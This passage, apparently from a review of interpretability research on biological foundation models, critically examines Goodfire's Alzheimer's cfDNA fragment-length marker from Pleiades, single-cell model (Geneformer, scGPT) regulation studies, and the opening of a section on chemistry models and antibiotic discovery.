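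The explanations rely on a second group of probes, each of which predicts a known annotation, such as a splice site, where the cell joins two exons. If the splice-site probe gives 0.9 for the normal sequence and 0.2 for the variant, the variant probably disrupts splicing. The changes across all these probes make up a disruption profile. A language model uses this profile, the disease prediction and information about the gene to write an explanation in plain English.

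The profile is better thought of as a second prediction from the same activations, about mechanism instead of disease. It doesn't explain how the first probe made its prediction, because the two sets of probes are separate. The first could respond to one aspect of a variant while the profile lists another.

Goodfire had a language model grade the explanations for 154 variants with well-established effects. The explanations scored 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those written from only basic information about the variant. This suggests that the profiles improve the explanations, but a language model may prefer explanations that sound specific, and human geneticists would be better judges.

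Interpretability contributed more here than to the designed phages, since the disruption profiles depend on reading Evo 2's activations. The disease probe is less clearly an interpretability result, because training a classifier on a foundation model's activations is standard practice. Brixi and colleagues had already done this with Evo 2 to identify harmful mutations in the breast-cancer gene BRCA1.

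Goodfire says that the explanations are hypotheses that need experiments and expert review. For a variant predicted to disrupt splicing, a laboratory could check whether cells carrying it produce abnormal RNA. Finding abnormal RNA would help patients and confirm a new claim about that variant, but biologists would already understand the mechanism. Goodfire acknowledges that probes for known annotations can't reveal unknown mechanisms, and suggests using SAEs to look for them.

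## Alzheimer's disease: a proposed blood marker from the Pleiades model

In January 2026, Goodfire reported that the lengths of DNA fragments in a person's blood could help detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire got the idea from studying Pleiades, a foundation model built by the company Prima Mente. It then tested the idea on patients with a simple formula that doesn't use Pleiades. The test was small, but none of the hypotheses from protein models has reached this stage.

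### DNA fragments in the blood

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where enzymes cut it into short pieces called cell-free DNA (cfDNA). According to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, half of it disappears within about 15 to 30 minutes, so a blood sample reflects what happened in the body very recently.

One thing researchers can measure in cfDNA is methylation. Cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to some of the Cs in their DNA, which affects which genes are active without changing the sequence. Different types of cell tag different places, so methylation gives clues about where the DNA came from. Suppose that 10% of the copies of some site carry a tag in neurons, and 90% do in all other cells. If 88% of the copies in a blood sample carry one, the share $s$ that came from neurons satisfies

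$$0.1s + 0.9(1-s) = 0.88$$

so $s$ is 2.5%. Researchers call this kind of calculation cell-type deconvolution.

Another is the length of each fragment, in base pairs (one base pair is one letter of DNA with its partner on the other strand). Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools, and a spool with its DNA is called a nucleosome. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* gives the usual explanation of the fragment lengths found in blood. About 147 base pairs wrap around the spool, and a linker protein holds about 20 more. The spool and linker protect this DNA from enzymes that cut DNA, so the most common fragment length is about 167 base pairs. Tumours generally release shorter fragments than healthy cells. The study of how cfDNA breaks up is called fragmentomics.

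Alzheimer's researchers had mostly focused on methylation. The review *Considering Biomarkers of Neurodegeneration in Alzheimer's Disease* called it particularly promising because it is stable in the blood and can identify the cells a DNA fragment came from. Goodfire also expected methylation to be the main signal.

### Pleiades and its Alzheimer's classifier

*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, a 2025 preprint, describes models with 90 million, 600 million and 7 billion parameters. Prima Mente trained them on 1.9 trillion tokens of its own human DNA data, where each token represents either a nucleotide or the presence of a methyl group. Like Evo 2, Pleiades first learned to predict the next token. Prima Mente then trained it further to reconstruct sequences.

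Goodfire studied the largest version and a classifier that Prima Mente had built on it. The classifier's data came from an Oxford University study of 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. The patients and controls were similar in age and sex. Their samples contained more than 30 billion fragments, and Prima Mente kept those from regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease.

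Pleiades turns each fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The classifier combines the embeddings of all the fragments from a region into one, then combines the region embeddings into one for the person, and predicts the diagnosis from that. The biotechnology newsletter Decoding Bio, in *BioByte 146*, gives the classifier's AUROC as 0.82. The trade magazine GEN reports an 89% success rate for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and 97% when combined with protein markers, but doesn't give the rate for the protein markers alone.

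### Nine features that track fragment length

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* starts with probes on Pleiades's last layer, which supplies the embeddings. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. Methylation and length were therefore both available to the classifier, though it might have used only one.

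Goodfire then trained a BatchTopK SAE on the same layer, using cfDNA from Pleiades's training data, and applied gradient attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's predictions. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

Gradient attribution can give low scores to signals that duplicate each other, so methylation might matter more than the attribution suggests. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, an account of the project for potential customers, mentions that the team also ablated the main signals to look for weaker ones they might be masking. This is a sensible check, though the research post relies on attribution for its case.

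The two signals are also hard to separate, because methylation affects how DNA breaks. Liu and colleagues note that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones, and Koul, Foda and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of methylation on fragmentation in 969 people. A feature that correlates with length could therefore carry some information about methylation.

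Fragment length may also be prominent in the last layer for reasons unrelated to disease. Pleiades can generate realistic cfDNA fragments, which presumably requires it to track how long a fragment already is so that it can end it in a plausible place. A classifier trained on only 81 people would probably rely on whatever information was easiest to extract. The attribution result is therefore good evidence of what this classifier uses, but weak evidence that length is a better marker of Alzheimer's than methylation.

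#### The curve

Goodfire next examined how Pleiades represents length. It reduced the embeddings to the three dimensions in which they vary most, and found that fragments of increasing length lie along a U-shaped curve. It then measured the curvature at each length, which is how sharply the path turns there:

$$\kappa = \left\|\frac{d\mathbf{T}}{ds}\right\|$$

Here $\mathbf{T}$ is the direction of the curve and $s$ is the distance along it. A straight line has a curvature of zero, and a circle of radius 2 has a curvature of 0.5 everywhere.

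The curve has special points near 147 and 167 base pairs, the lengths of DNA around a nucleosome core without and with the linker. Goodfire describes these points inconsistently, reporting a minimum of the curvature near 167 in its results section but peaks at both lengths in its discussion. Either way, Pleiades seems to have learned something already known about how cells package DNA.

Goodfire suggests that the model may represent these lengths in extra detail because they are more useful for later tasks. But fragments of about 167 base pairs are also the most common in blood, and a model would learn to represent common lengths well whether or not they help with diagnosis. Decoding Bio describes Pleiades as frozen during this work, meaning that training the classifier didn't change the model's parameters. If so, the curve reflects cfDNA in general and contains no information about Alzheimer's.

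### A classifier without the network

To test the idea about length, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier from direct measurements of the blood samples. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, including the mean, the median and the share of fragments in size ranges suggested by the curve, for each of 354 regions associated with four types of neural and immune cell. This gave $7 \times 354 = 2{,}478$ candidate measurements.

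Samples processed in different batches can differ for purely technical reasons, so Goodfire replaced the raw values with ranks. For example, if one person's mean fragment lengths in regions A, B and C are 165, 171 and 168 base pairs, the ranks are 1, 3 and 2. These ranks would stay the same if a laboratory's procedure made every fragment appear 5 base pairs longer.

Ranking also removes any uniform difference between patients and controls. If Alzheimer's shortened fragments by the same amount everywhere, the ranks of a patient's mean lengths wouldn't change. The proposed marker therefore depends on which regions have short fragments relative to the patient's other regions, and doesn't show that patients have shorter fragments overall.

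Goodfire chose among the candidates by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the same group of people, with some people appearing more than once in a sample. It ran the selection on 100 samples and kept the eleven candidates that were selected in at least 90. It then used these in a logistic regression, which has the same form as a probe but takes ranked measurements from the blood instead of numbers inside a network.

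Goodfire calls this step distillation. The word usually means training a small model to copy a larger one's outputs, as Schut and colleagues did with their student networks in chess. Goodfire instead selected measurements by how well they separated patients from controls. Success would therefore show that fragment length helps predict Alzheimer's, but not that Pleiades combines lengths in the same way.

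A disproportionate number of the 11 measurements were of the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core. Goodfire sees this as support for the idea that changes in how diseased cells package their DNA produce truncated fragments. It also found known Alzheimer's risk genes near the most informative regions. Their presence there is weak evidence, because all 354 regions came from cell types chosen for their relevance to the disease, so many nearby genes would look relevant whichever regions were selected.

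### Results on 25 people

Goodfire tested the classifier on 25 people from a second cohort, OPTIMA, which differed from the first mainly in age, in how doctors made the diagnosis, and in any batch effects from collecting and sequencing the samples. It ran the same selection procedure on measurements of methylation and cell type, and also tried combinations:

| Measurements | AUROC | 95% interval |
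|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The second cohort is essential because the selection could easily have found coincidences in the first. The training data had 2,478 candidates for 81 people, or about 31 per person. Even if none of the candidates had any connection with Alzheimer's, about 25 would pass a significance test at the 1% level. Bootstrapping offers limited protection, since a coincidence among the 81 people will recur in most samples drawn from them. There is no reason to expect the same coincidence in 25 other people, so the score of 0.78 is evidence that some of the signal is real.

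The interval is very wide, though, and its lower end is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Suppose 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's. There would be $12 \times 13 = 156$ pairs of a patient and a control, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the patient had the higher score in about 122 of them. If one patient's score dropped from above every control's to below every control's, the AUROC would fall by $13/156$, or about 0.08.

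The comparison with methylation is weaker still. The intervals for length and methylation overlap between 0.56 and 0.79. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but the widths imply standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.13. If the errors were independent, the difference of 0.23 would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.13^2} \approx 0.16$$

which puts it only about 1.4 standard errors from zero. Both classifiers scored the same 25 people, so a direct comparison person by person could be more precise. On these numbers alone, Goodfire's statement that length generalises better is plausible but unproven.

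*Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*, a review from August 2025, describes other research that used methylation to detect DNA from neurons in plasma (the liquid part of blood) and identified every participant with Alzheimer's. Goodfire's methylation measurements, which included the mean and standard deviation in each region, may have been a poor way to extract the signal from 81 people.

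Goodfire also concludes that methylation and cell type add information beyond length, because the combined score is 0.84. In the example above, a gain of 0.06 is about nine of the 156 pairs, and a single patient can account for more than that.

The final classifier was last tested on a Parkinson's disease dataset, where its AUROC was 0.51 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier detects Alzheimer's specifically and might help doctors tell the two diseases apart. The result counts against the classifier responding to any neurodegenerative disease. However, a classifier that relied on something peculiar to the Alzheimer's cohorts would also score about 0.5 on a Parkinson's dataset. A more direct test would run the classifier on blood samples from Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients at the same clinics and check whether it could distinguish them.

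### Sample handling and other illnesses

Liu and colleagues warn that the type of collection tube and the delay before processing the blood can change the distribution of fragment lengths, partly because white blood cells break open in the tube and add their own DNA. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* examined 219 clinical samples and found shorter fragments in blood processed immediately than in archived samples. The same study found no significant differences between three collection protocols in 23 healthy volunteers, so careful handling seems to control the problem.

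Storage can also affect cell-free DNA. *Impact of Long-Term Plasma Storage on Cell-Free DNA Epigenetic Biomarker Studies* examined 1,070 samples and linked longer storage to more contamination with DNA from cells. According to the review *Decoding Glioblastoma Through Liquid Biopsy*, repeated freezing and thawing degrades fragments shorter than 150 base pairs. This degradation is especially relevant because many of Goodfire's 11 measurements count fragments shorter than the nucleosome core.

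Sample handling could produce a false marker only if patients' and controls' samples were handled differently, for example if a clinic stored patients' blood for years and recruited the controls later. Ranking helps correct for changes that affect all regions equally, but not for changes that affect some more than others. Handling could also explain the OPTIMA result only if that cohort had a similar difference that affected the same regions in the same direction. This makes handling a less likely explanation, though 25 people are too few to rule it out.

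A confounder that comes from the patients themselves would be harder to rule out. People with Alzheimer's may have more vascular disease than controls of the same age, or take different drugs. In *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, Adleff, Annapragada and colleagues (2026) studied 1,576 people, including people with vascular, autoimmune and neurodegenerative disease, and found changes in fragmentation across a range of conditions. A difference in general health could therefore produce the same result in both of Goodfire's cohorts.

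Goodfire acknowledges much of this. It says the sample is small and from a limited population, and that interpretability can't determine whether a feature reflects disease biology or an artefact of how the data were collected.

### How new the marker is

Medical researchers were using fragment length long before Pleiades. Liu and colleagues trace the term "cfDNA fragmentomics" to a 2012 patent based on shorter fragments in cancer patients, and also describe uses in prenatal testing. *Early detection of multiple cancer types using multidimensional cell-free DNA fragmentomics* (2025) reports a test that combined genetic and fragment measurements. In an independent cohort, the test detected cancer in 87.4% of 677 cancer patients and gave a negative result for 97.8% of 687 people without cancer.

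Researchers had also used this approach to study brain disease before. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared 48 people who had recently had a stroke with 20 healthy people.

Goodfire itself cites the cancer research. The body of its research post claims only that nobody had systematically applied fragmentomics to Alzheimer's, which is narrower than the claim in the title. But the 2025 review that discussed methylation also describes a comparison of cfDNA from Alzheimer's patients and healthy controls. The two groups had similar total amounts of cfDNA but notably different fragmentation patterns, and the review suggests using these differences for diagnosis.

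An entry in a European genetic data archive, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, describes a larger study that detected Alzheimer's from fragmentation patterns in 645 older people. The entry has no date, so it doesn't show who was first. The study provides some independent support for the idea that Alzheimer's is associated with changes in fragmentation, but it doesn't test Goodfire's 11 measurements.

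Fragment length was already an established class of marker in cancer, and others had noticed differences in fragmentation in Alzheimer's, so "novel class of biomarkers" is too strong. But the particular combination of regions and measures may well be new, and so may the evidence that length matters more than methylation in this kind of classifier.

Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a page about its commercial work, calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Elsewhere, Goodfire describes it as an early proof of concept whose biological basis remains unknown. The result is still a hypothesis, since a cohort of 25 is too small to confirm it.

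Even if the marker is confirmed, existing blood tests may be more accurate. According to the Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Blood Test Could Bring Highly Accurate Diagnosis Into Everyday Clinical Care* (2026), doctors in a study of ordinary clinical practice made the correct diagnosis about 90% of the time after seeing the results of one such test. An AUROC of 0.78 corresponds to an accuracy of about 71% if half the people tested have the disease and the scores of people with and without it follow bell curves of equal width. The comparison is rough because the doctors also knew their patients, but it suggests that fragment length would be more useful as an addition to protein markers than as a replacement.

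### Choosing which hypotheses to test

Goodfire says the contribution it most wants to highlight is "hypothesis triage", which means using interpretability to decide which ideas deserve an experiment. Prima Mente had a classifier that seemed to work and thousands of possible biomarkers that might explain its results. Laboratory time is expensive, and developing a diagnostic test requires committing to particular measurements. Studying the classifier led the team to prioritize DNA fragment length over methylation, where it would otherwise have started.

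The claim that interpretability helps with triage is more modest than a claim of discovery, and more convincing. The model can sometimes be wrong about biology, as long as its internals point to true hypotheses more often than other ways of choosing candidates do. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are real and a laboratory can test 20. If it chose at random, it would find 0.2 real ones on average. If interpretability raised the success rate among the chosen candidates from 1% to 10%, the laboratory would find two on average.

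Researchers without an interpreted model, however, rarely choose what to measure at random. Fragmentomics was already an active field, and the sequencing data that give methylation also give the length of each fragment. A researcher without access to Pleiades could have run Goodfire's selection procedure on length, methylation and cell type, and compared the results in an afternoon or two of computing. The resulting table would have been nearly the same, apart from the size ranges Goodfire took from the curve. Interpreting Pleiades gave Goodfire a reason to try length, and Goodfire then used ordinary statistics to choose 11 of 2,478 measurements.

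One case isn't enough to judge whether triage works. That would take a series of projects in which researchers recorded hypotheses from a model's internals, from experts and from simple statistical screening, then tested them all. The model's advantage should be greatest where the possible signals are too varied to list in advance, which wasn't really true of cfDNA.

### The larger validation

In January 2026, Goodfire said that validation in larger cohorts was under way. In its customer account, it also promised a publication on the biomarkers, but none appears to have come out by early October 2026. The machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML list a 2026 paper on the model itself, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, but its abstract doesn't mention the marker or any Alzheimer's result.

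There has been little independent comment on the work. Decoding Bio welcomed it as a way to turn a model's internals into testable hypotheses, and compared the combined classifier's 0.84 with the original's 0.82. The simple classifier's interval runs from 0.66 to 0.97, so it could be much better or much worse than the original. GEN repeated without question the description of fragmentation patterns as a novel class of biomarkers.

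Prima Mente may be able to collect the data it needs through SANDBOX, a clinical study of people with suspected neurodegenerative disease at 15 sites in the UK. GEN reports that Pleiades is part of the study. Narrowing the interval for fragment length from about ±0.20 to ±0.05 would take about 380 people, because the width of an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people. Prima Mente and Goodfire would need to fix the 11 measurements and their weights beforehand, and have laboratories process every sample the same way without knowing the diagnosis. Including people with vascular disease and other kinds of dementia would also help show whether the pattern is specific to Alzheimer's.

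## Single cells: Geneformer and scGPT yield little about gene regulation

Nearly every cell in a person's body has the same DNA, but a neuron and a white blood cell use different genes. A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and laboratories can now count the RNA copies of thousands of genes in individual cells. The count for a gene is its expression level.

Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on such counts from about 30 million and 33 million cells, respectively. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by expression, while scGPT receives the expression levels. Both learned by predicting hidden parts of their input, as ESM-2 did with amino acids.

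Biologists hoped to learn from these models which genes control which others. Many of the controlling genes code for transcription factors, and biologists call the full set of these links a gene regulatory network. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, describe two common ways to read the network out of a model. One is a simulated knockout, which scores the influence of gene $i$ on gene $j$ as

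$$s_{ij} = M(\mathbf{x})_j - M(\mathbf{x}_{\neg i})_j$$

where $M(\mathbf{x})_j$ is the model's prediction for gene $j$ in cell $\mathbf{x}$, and $\mathbf{x}_{\neg i}$ is the same cell with gene $i$ set to zero. The other adds up the model's attention weights, which are the strengths of the connections its attention heads make between the two genes.

### Genes that are active together

Both methods can mistake co-expression, which means that genes are active together, for control. Suppose transcription factor A turns up genes B and C, which have no effect on each other:

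| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cell 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Cell 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A model can predict C correctly in every cell as either 3 × A or 1.5 × B. If it uses B, a simulated knockout of B in cell 2 lowers the prediction for C from 6 to 0, so B appears to control C. In a real cell, removing B would leave C at 6, because A would still be active. More cells of the same kind wouldn't correct this error, since B would predict C in those too.

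An experiment that changes B can settle the question. CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) lowers the activity of a chosen gene in living cells. One CRISPRi dataset covers about 2,000 genes, targeted one at a time across more than 640,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line.

### Attention compared with correlation

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used this dataset to test Geneformer's attention weights. For each lowered gene, he ranked the other genes by attention and checked whether the ones that really changed were near the top. He compared this with ranking them by ordinary correlation and by measures that involve only one gene at a time. He also repeated the test on RPE1, a line of cells from the retina. These are the AUROCs:

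| Ranking | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of each gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Variance, mean and detection rate | 0.895 | 0.942 |

In K562 cells, attention did no better than a simple correlation calculated from one dataset. How much a gene's level varies between cells was a far better predictor than either. But this variance gives the same ranking whichever gene the laboratory lowered, so it contains no information about which gene controls which. It probably works because some genes respond to almost any disturbance.

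Attention did beat correlation in RPE1, the main exception to the negative result. However, adding attention to the three single-gene measures changed the AUROC by only 0.0001 there and by −0.0004 in K562. Kendiukhov concludes that attention was just a better proxy for those measures in RPE1.

He also removed the 50 attention heads in Geneformer that best matched TRRUST, a database of known links between transcription factors and their targets. This lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, which could be chance. Removing 20 random heads instead lowered it to 0.697, so the heads that best matched TRRUST mattered no more than others on this test.

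Attention in the later layers matched TRRUST better than chance. It isn't clear how much of the match is due to expression levels. In one analysis, adjusting for them removed about 76% of the above-chance match, but according to the paper's discussion, 97% survives the adjustment.

### SAE features and the CRISPRi test

Attention is only one part of a network, so a model could store information about regulation elsewhere. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained TopK SAEs on every layer of both models. This gave 82,525 features for Geneformer's 18 layers and 24,527 for scGPT's 12. He labeled each feature by testing whether the 20 genes on which it was most active overlapped with known pathways, processes or interactions in five databases. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's had a match, and the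 share ranged from 29% to 59% across layers. One feature, for example, is most active on genes for cell division.

The sizes of these catalogues mostly reflect Kendiukhov's settings. He gave each Geneformer layer a dictionary of 4,608 directions, four times the 1,152 dimensions of an activation, and nearly all the directions stayed in use. He claims that Geneformer packs at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70, but that total combines 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. The ratio within each layer is about four because of the dictionary size he chose.

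Independent work supports the finding that SAEs recover known biology from these models. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, studied immune cells using scGPT and another model, scVI. To find the genes behind a feature, they took a cell in which it was active and a similar cell in which it wasn't. They copied one gene's level at a time from the second cell to the first and measured the change in the feature. Many features were specific to one type of cell. An immunologist found the features easier to interpret than single neurons, but for nearly half of the features, neither the immunologist nor an automated search of known pathways found a meaning.

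Kendiukhov's test for regulation used 100 genes from the CRISPRi data, including 48 transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST. It had three steps:

1. Run 20 cells in which the laboratory had lowered the gene through Geneformer, and calculate the SAE's feature strengths at layer 11.
2. Compare these with strengths in unaltered cells to find features that respond, meaning that their strength changes reliably and by more than a set amount.
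3. For each transcription factor, check whether the top 20 genes of the responding features include more of its known targets than chance would predict.

Suppose a factor has 40 known targets among 2,000 genes. A random set of 20 genes would contain 0.4 of them on average, and fewer than one in a thousand such sets would contain four or more. A responding feature with four of the targets among its top 20 genes would pass.

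Lowering a gene's expression changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, so Geneformer's activations do reflect a change in the cell. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6%) passed the third step, and Kendiukhov had set 30% as a criterion for success. Even these 3 may have passed by chance, since about 2.4 would be expected to pass if none had a real link and each had a 5% chance of passing anyway.

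The first SAEs were trained only on K562, a single cell type that uses a limited range of transcription factors, which might have produced a poor dictionary. Kendiukhov therefore trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562 and immune, kidney and lung cells. Of the 48 factors, 5 passed, none of them among the original 3. He concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, not in the SAE or its training data. The lack of overlap suggests that the passes were mostly noise, but changing the training cells rules out only one possible fault in the tools.

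A model that had learned regulation could also fail the test, because TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real links and a feature's top 20 genes leave little room for a factor's targets. Passing would not show that a model had learned regulation either, because Geneformer's input came from cells in which the targets had already changed. A feature for those genes could respond to their new levels even if nothing in the model connected them to the transcription factor. A better test would be to lower only the transcription factor in an unaltered cell's input and check whether features for its targets change. Kendiukhov did not run the CRISPRi test on scGPT.

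### Removing features and measuring later ones

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, studied how features affect one another. He removed a feature at one layer, ran the rest of the network, and measured every feature in later layers that had an SAE. Over 200 cells, he counted a link if the average change was more than half its standard deviation and went in the same direction in over 70% of cells. He did this for 90 to 120 source features in each of four set-ups, which gave 96,892 links in total:

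| Model | SAE training cells | Cells tested | Links | Coherent | "Inhibitory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | K562 | K562 | 52,116 | 52.9% | 80.1% |
| Geneformer | Mixed | K562 | 8,298 | 68.8% | 79.9% |
| Geneformer | Mixed | Mixed | 5,098 | 68.5% | 89.4% |
| scGPT | Mixed | Mixed | 31,380 | 53.0% | 65.5% |

A link counts as biologically coherent if the features at its two ends share at least one database label. The percentages cover only links with labels at both ends. Kendiukhov says 53% is far above chance because there are thousands of possible labels, but he gives no measured baseline.

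Chance could produce a figure like this. He chose the source features that had the most and strongest labels, and some linked features in the study share more than 140 labels. Suppose 2,000 labels are in use, a source feature has 160 of them and a later feature has 8. If the labels were random, the chance of sharing none would be $(1 - 160/2000)^8 = 0.92^8 \approx 0.51$, so about 49% of unrelated pairs would count as coherent. The study lacks a baseline that pairs each source feature with random later features that have as many labels as its real targets. A companion paper, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), traced every active feature at one layer and reports systematic annotation bias in earlier selective analyses.

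The word "inhibitory" is also misleading. It means that removing the source feature weakened the later one, so the source had been supporting it, which biologists would call activation. Interpreting the 65% to 89% range would require knowing how often removing a random direction of the same size also weakens later features.

One result in the study does have a baseline. Kendiukhov found 1,142 pairs of biological processes linked in both models, compared with about 107 when he shuffled the labels. The links therefore aren't random, but two models trained on similar data would likely pick up the same co-expression.

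He then used the links to predict how individual genes would change and checked the predictions against the CRISPRi data. The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs, and the predicted and measured sizes of the changes had a correlation of 0.038. If most genes change in the same direction, always guessing that direction would also beat 50%, so the 56.4% needs a stronger baseline than 50%. Of 599 genes whose expression was lowered, 36 had predicted targets that responded more than other genes at the 5% significance level, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

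The study also lists 29,864 links as candidate new relationships because the processes they connect share fewer than three genes in reference databases. But it lists two of its leading examples as sharing 20 and 43 genes. Because the gene-level predictions are so close to chance, a laboratory would have little reason to test these candidates.

### Predicting the effect of altering a gene

If these models contained a good map of gene regulation, they should be able to predict the effect of altering a gene, and this can be tested without looking inside them. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) cites three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 in which single-cell foundation models didn't consistently beat simpler methods. Posner and colleagues (2026) also wrote that the models do not yet outperform such methods.

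One simple baseline predicts the average altered cell, whichever gene was altered. It is hard to beat when most alterations have similar effects. Suppose lowering any gene reduces the same ten growth genes by 2 units each and two targets specific to that gene by 1 unit each. Predicting no change would give a squared error of 42 units, with $10 \times 2^2 = 40$ from the shared changes and 2 from the specific ones. Predicting only the shared changes would remove 40 of those 42 units.

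Newer models are trained directly on altered cells. One of them, STATE, predicts how a set of unaltered cells would look after an alteration. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attached it to scGPT and trained the combined model on simulated cells with 128 genes, including about 8,000 altered cells for each gene. It captured the main direction of the responses, with a correlation of 0.70, but its error over all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 when the average altered cell was used as the prediction. Training on alterations therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, though this was a small simulation and STATE may perform differently on large sets of real cells.

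### Whether regulation is missing or the tools miss it

The poor results could mean that the models never learned regulation, or that they learned it in a form the tools can't detect. Kendiukhov's studies can't fully separate these explanations. He acknowledges that the attention tests lacked a decisive positive control, meaning a case where the same tests recovered regulation known to be there.

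Much of the evidence about these models' internals also comes from him. He alone wrote the attention, SAE and circuit studies, and *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) continues the same line of work. The three studies mostly rely on the same models and CRISPRi data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

Qi and colleagues agree that simulated knockouts and attention do badly, sometimes no better than chance, but they blame the methods. Setting a gene's level to zero is a much bigger change if it starts at 8 than if it starts at 0.5, so scores for different genes aren't comparable. They instead set all genes to the same artificial level, change one gene to several other levels, and record how the prediction for a second gene responds. They also measure the slope of this response at different levels. They then train a classifier,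 which they call a translator, on known regulatory links to predict from these measurements whether one gene regulates another. They report that it performs well above chance, and better than earlier methods, on genes and datasets absent from its training.

This is the best evidence that the models contain information about regulation. But a classifier can score well by recognising genes that have many known links, without learning which genes they control. In one of Kendiukhov's tests, shuffling the links while keeping each gene's number of links the same lowered the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.69. The translator's scores would need a similar control. If they passed, the translator could propose new links to test with CRISPRi experiments.

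Geneformer and scGPT probably learned little about gene regulation beyond what co-expression reveals. Their training did not favor causal genes over correlated ones, and other groups' prediction benchmarks, which don't depend on interpretability tools, support the same conclusion. But weak predictions aren't conclusive either, because a model's predictions might not use all the information it contains.

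Simulated cells could provide the missing positive control, because researchers know the true network. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested attribution on their simulated cells and found that the conclusions depended strongly on the choice of biological reference, baseline and null model. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one model on unaltered cells and another on altered ones, confirm that the second beats simple baselines on alterations it has never seen, and then apply the same tools to both. If the tools recovered the network only from the model trained on altered cells, a flaw in the tools would be unlikely to explain the failure with the other model.

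## Chemistry: explaining models of molecules and materials

Chemists can often buy a molecule and test it within weeks, so hypotheses about molecules are easier to check than hypotheses about gene regulation or dementia. Explaining a model has also led to a clear, confirmed finding in chemistry, a new structural class of antibiotics, although the researchers who found it did not examine the internals of their networks.

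### Text, graphs and positions

The simplest way to give a network a molecule is as text. In SMILES, the usual notation, ethanol is `CCO` and acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`, with the hydrogens left out. Parentheses mark a branch and `=` marks a double bond. A pair of matching digits closes a ring, so `C1CCCCC1` is a ring of six carbons. Chemical language models learn from millions of these strings, much as ESM-2 learns from protein sequences. A molecule can have many valid strings (ethanol is also `OCC`), so software usually picks a standard one, called the canonical string.

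A graph avoids this problem by listing the atoms and the bonds between them. In a graph neural network, each atom starts with numbers that describe it and repeatedly updates them using its neighbours' numbers. Suppose ethanol's two carbons start at 0 and its oxygen at 1, and each atom adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. After one round, the carbon bonded to the oxygen has 1, as does the oxygen, while the far carbon still has 0. After two rounds, the far carbon also has 1, so its number now reflects an oxygen two bonds away. The network then combines the numbers from all the atoms into a prediction for the molecule.

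Some properties depend on exactly where the atoms are. For a crystal, as *Composable Crystals* (2026) explains, the input is the repeating unit's atom types and coordinates, plus a matrix for how the unit repeats in space. Machine-learned interatomic potentials take such positions and predict the energy $E$. The force on atom $i$ at position $\mathbf{r}_i$ is then

$$\mathbf{F}_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{r}_i}$$

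which lets researchers simulate how atoms move without repeating a slow quantum-mechanical calculation at every step.

### A new class of antibiotics

Felix Wong and colleagues published *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* in *Nature* in December 2023. They tested whether 39,312 compounds stopped *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether they harmed human cells. They trained groups of graph neural networks on the results and used them to predict the antibiotic activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 other compounds.

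For compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, the team looked for a rationale, meaning a small part of the molecule that the network still scores highly by itself. A made-up molecule with four parts in a chain shows the idea:

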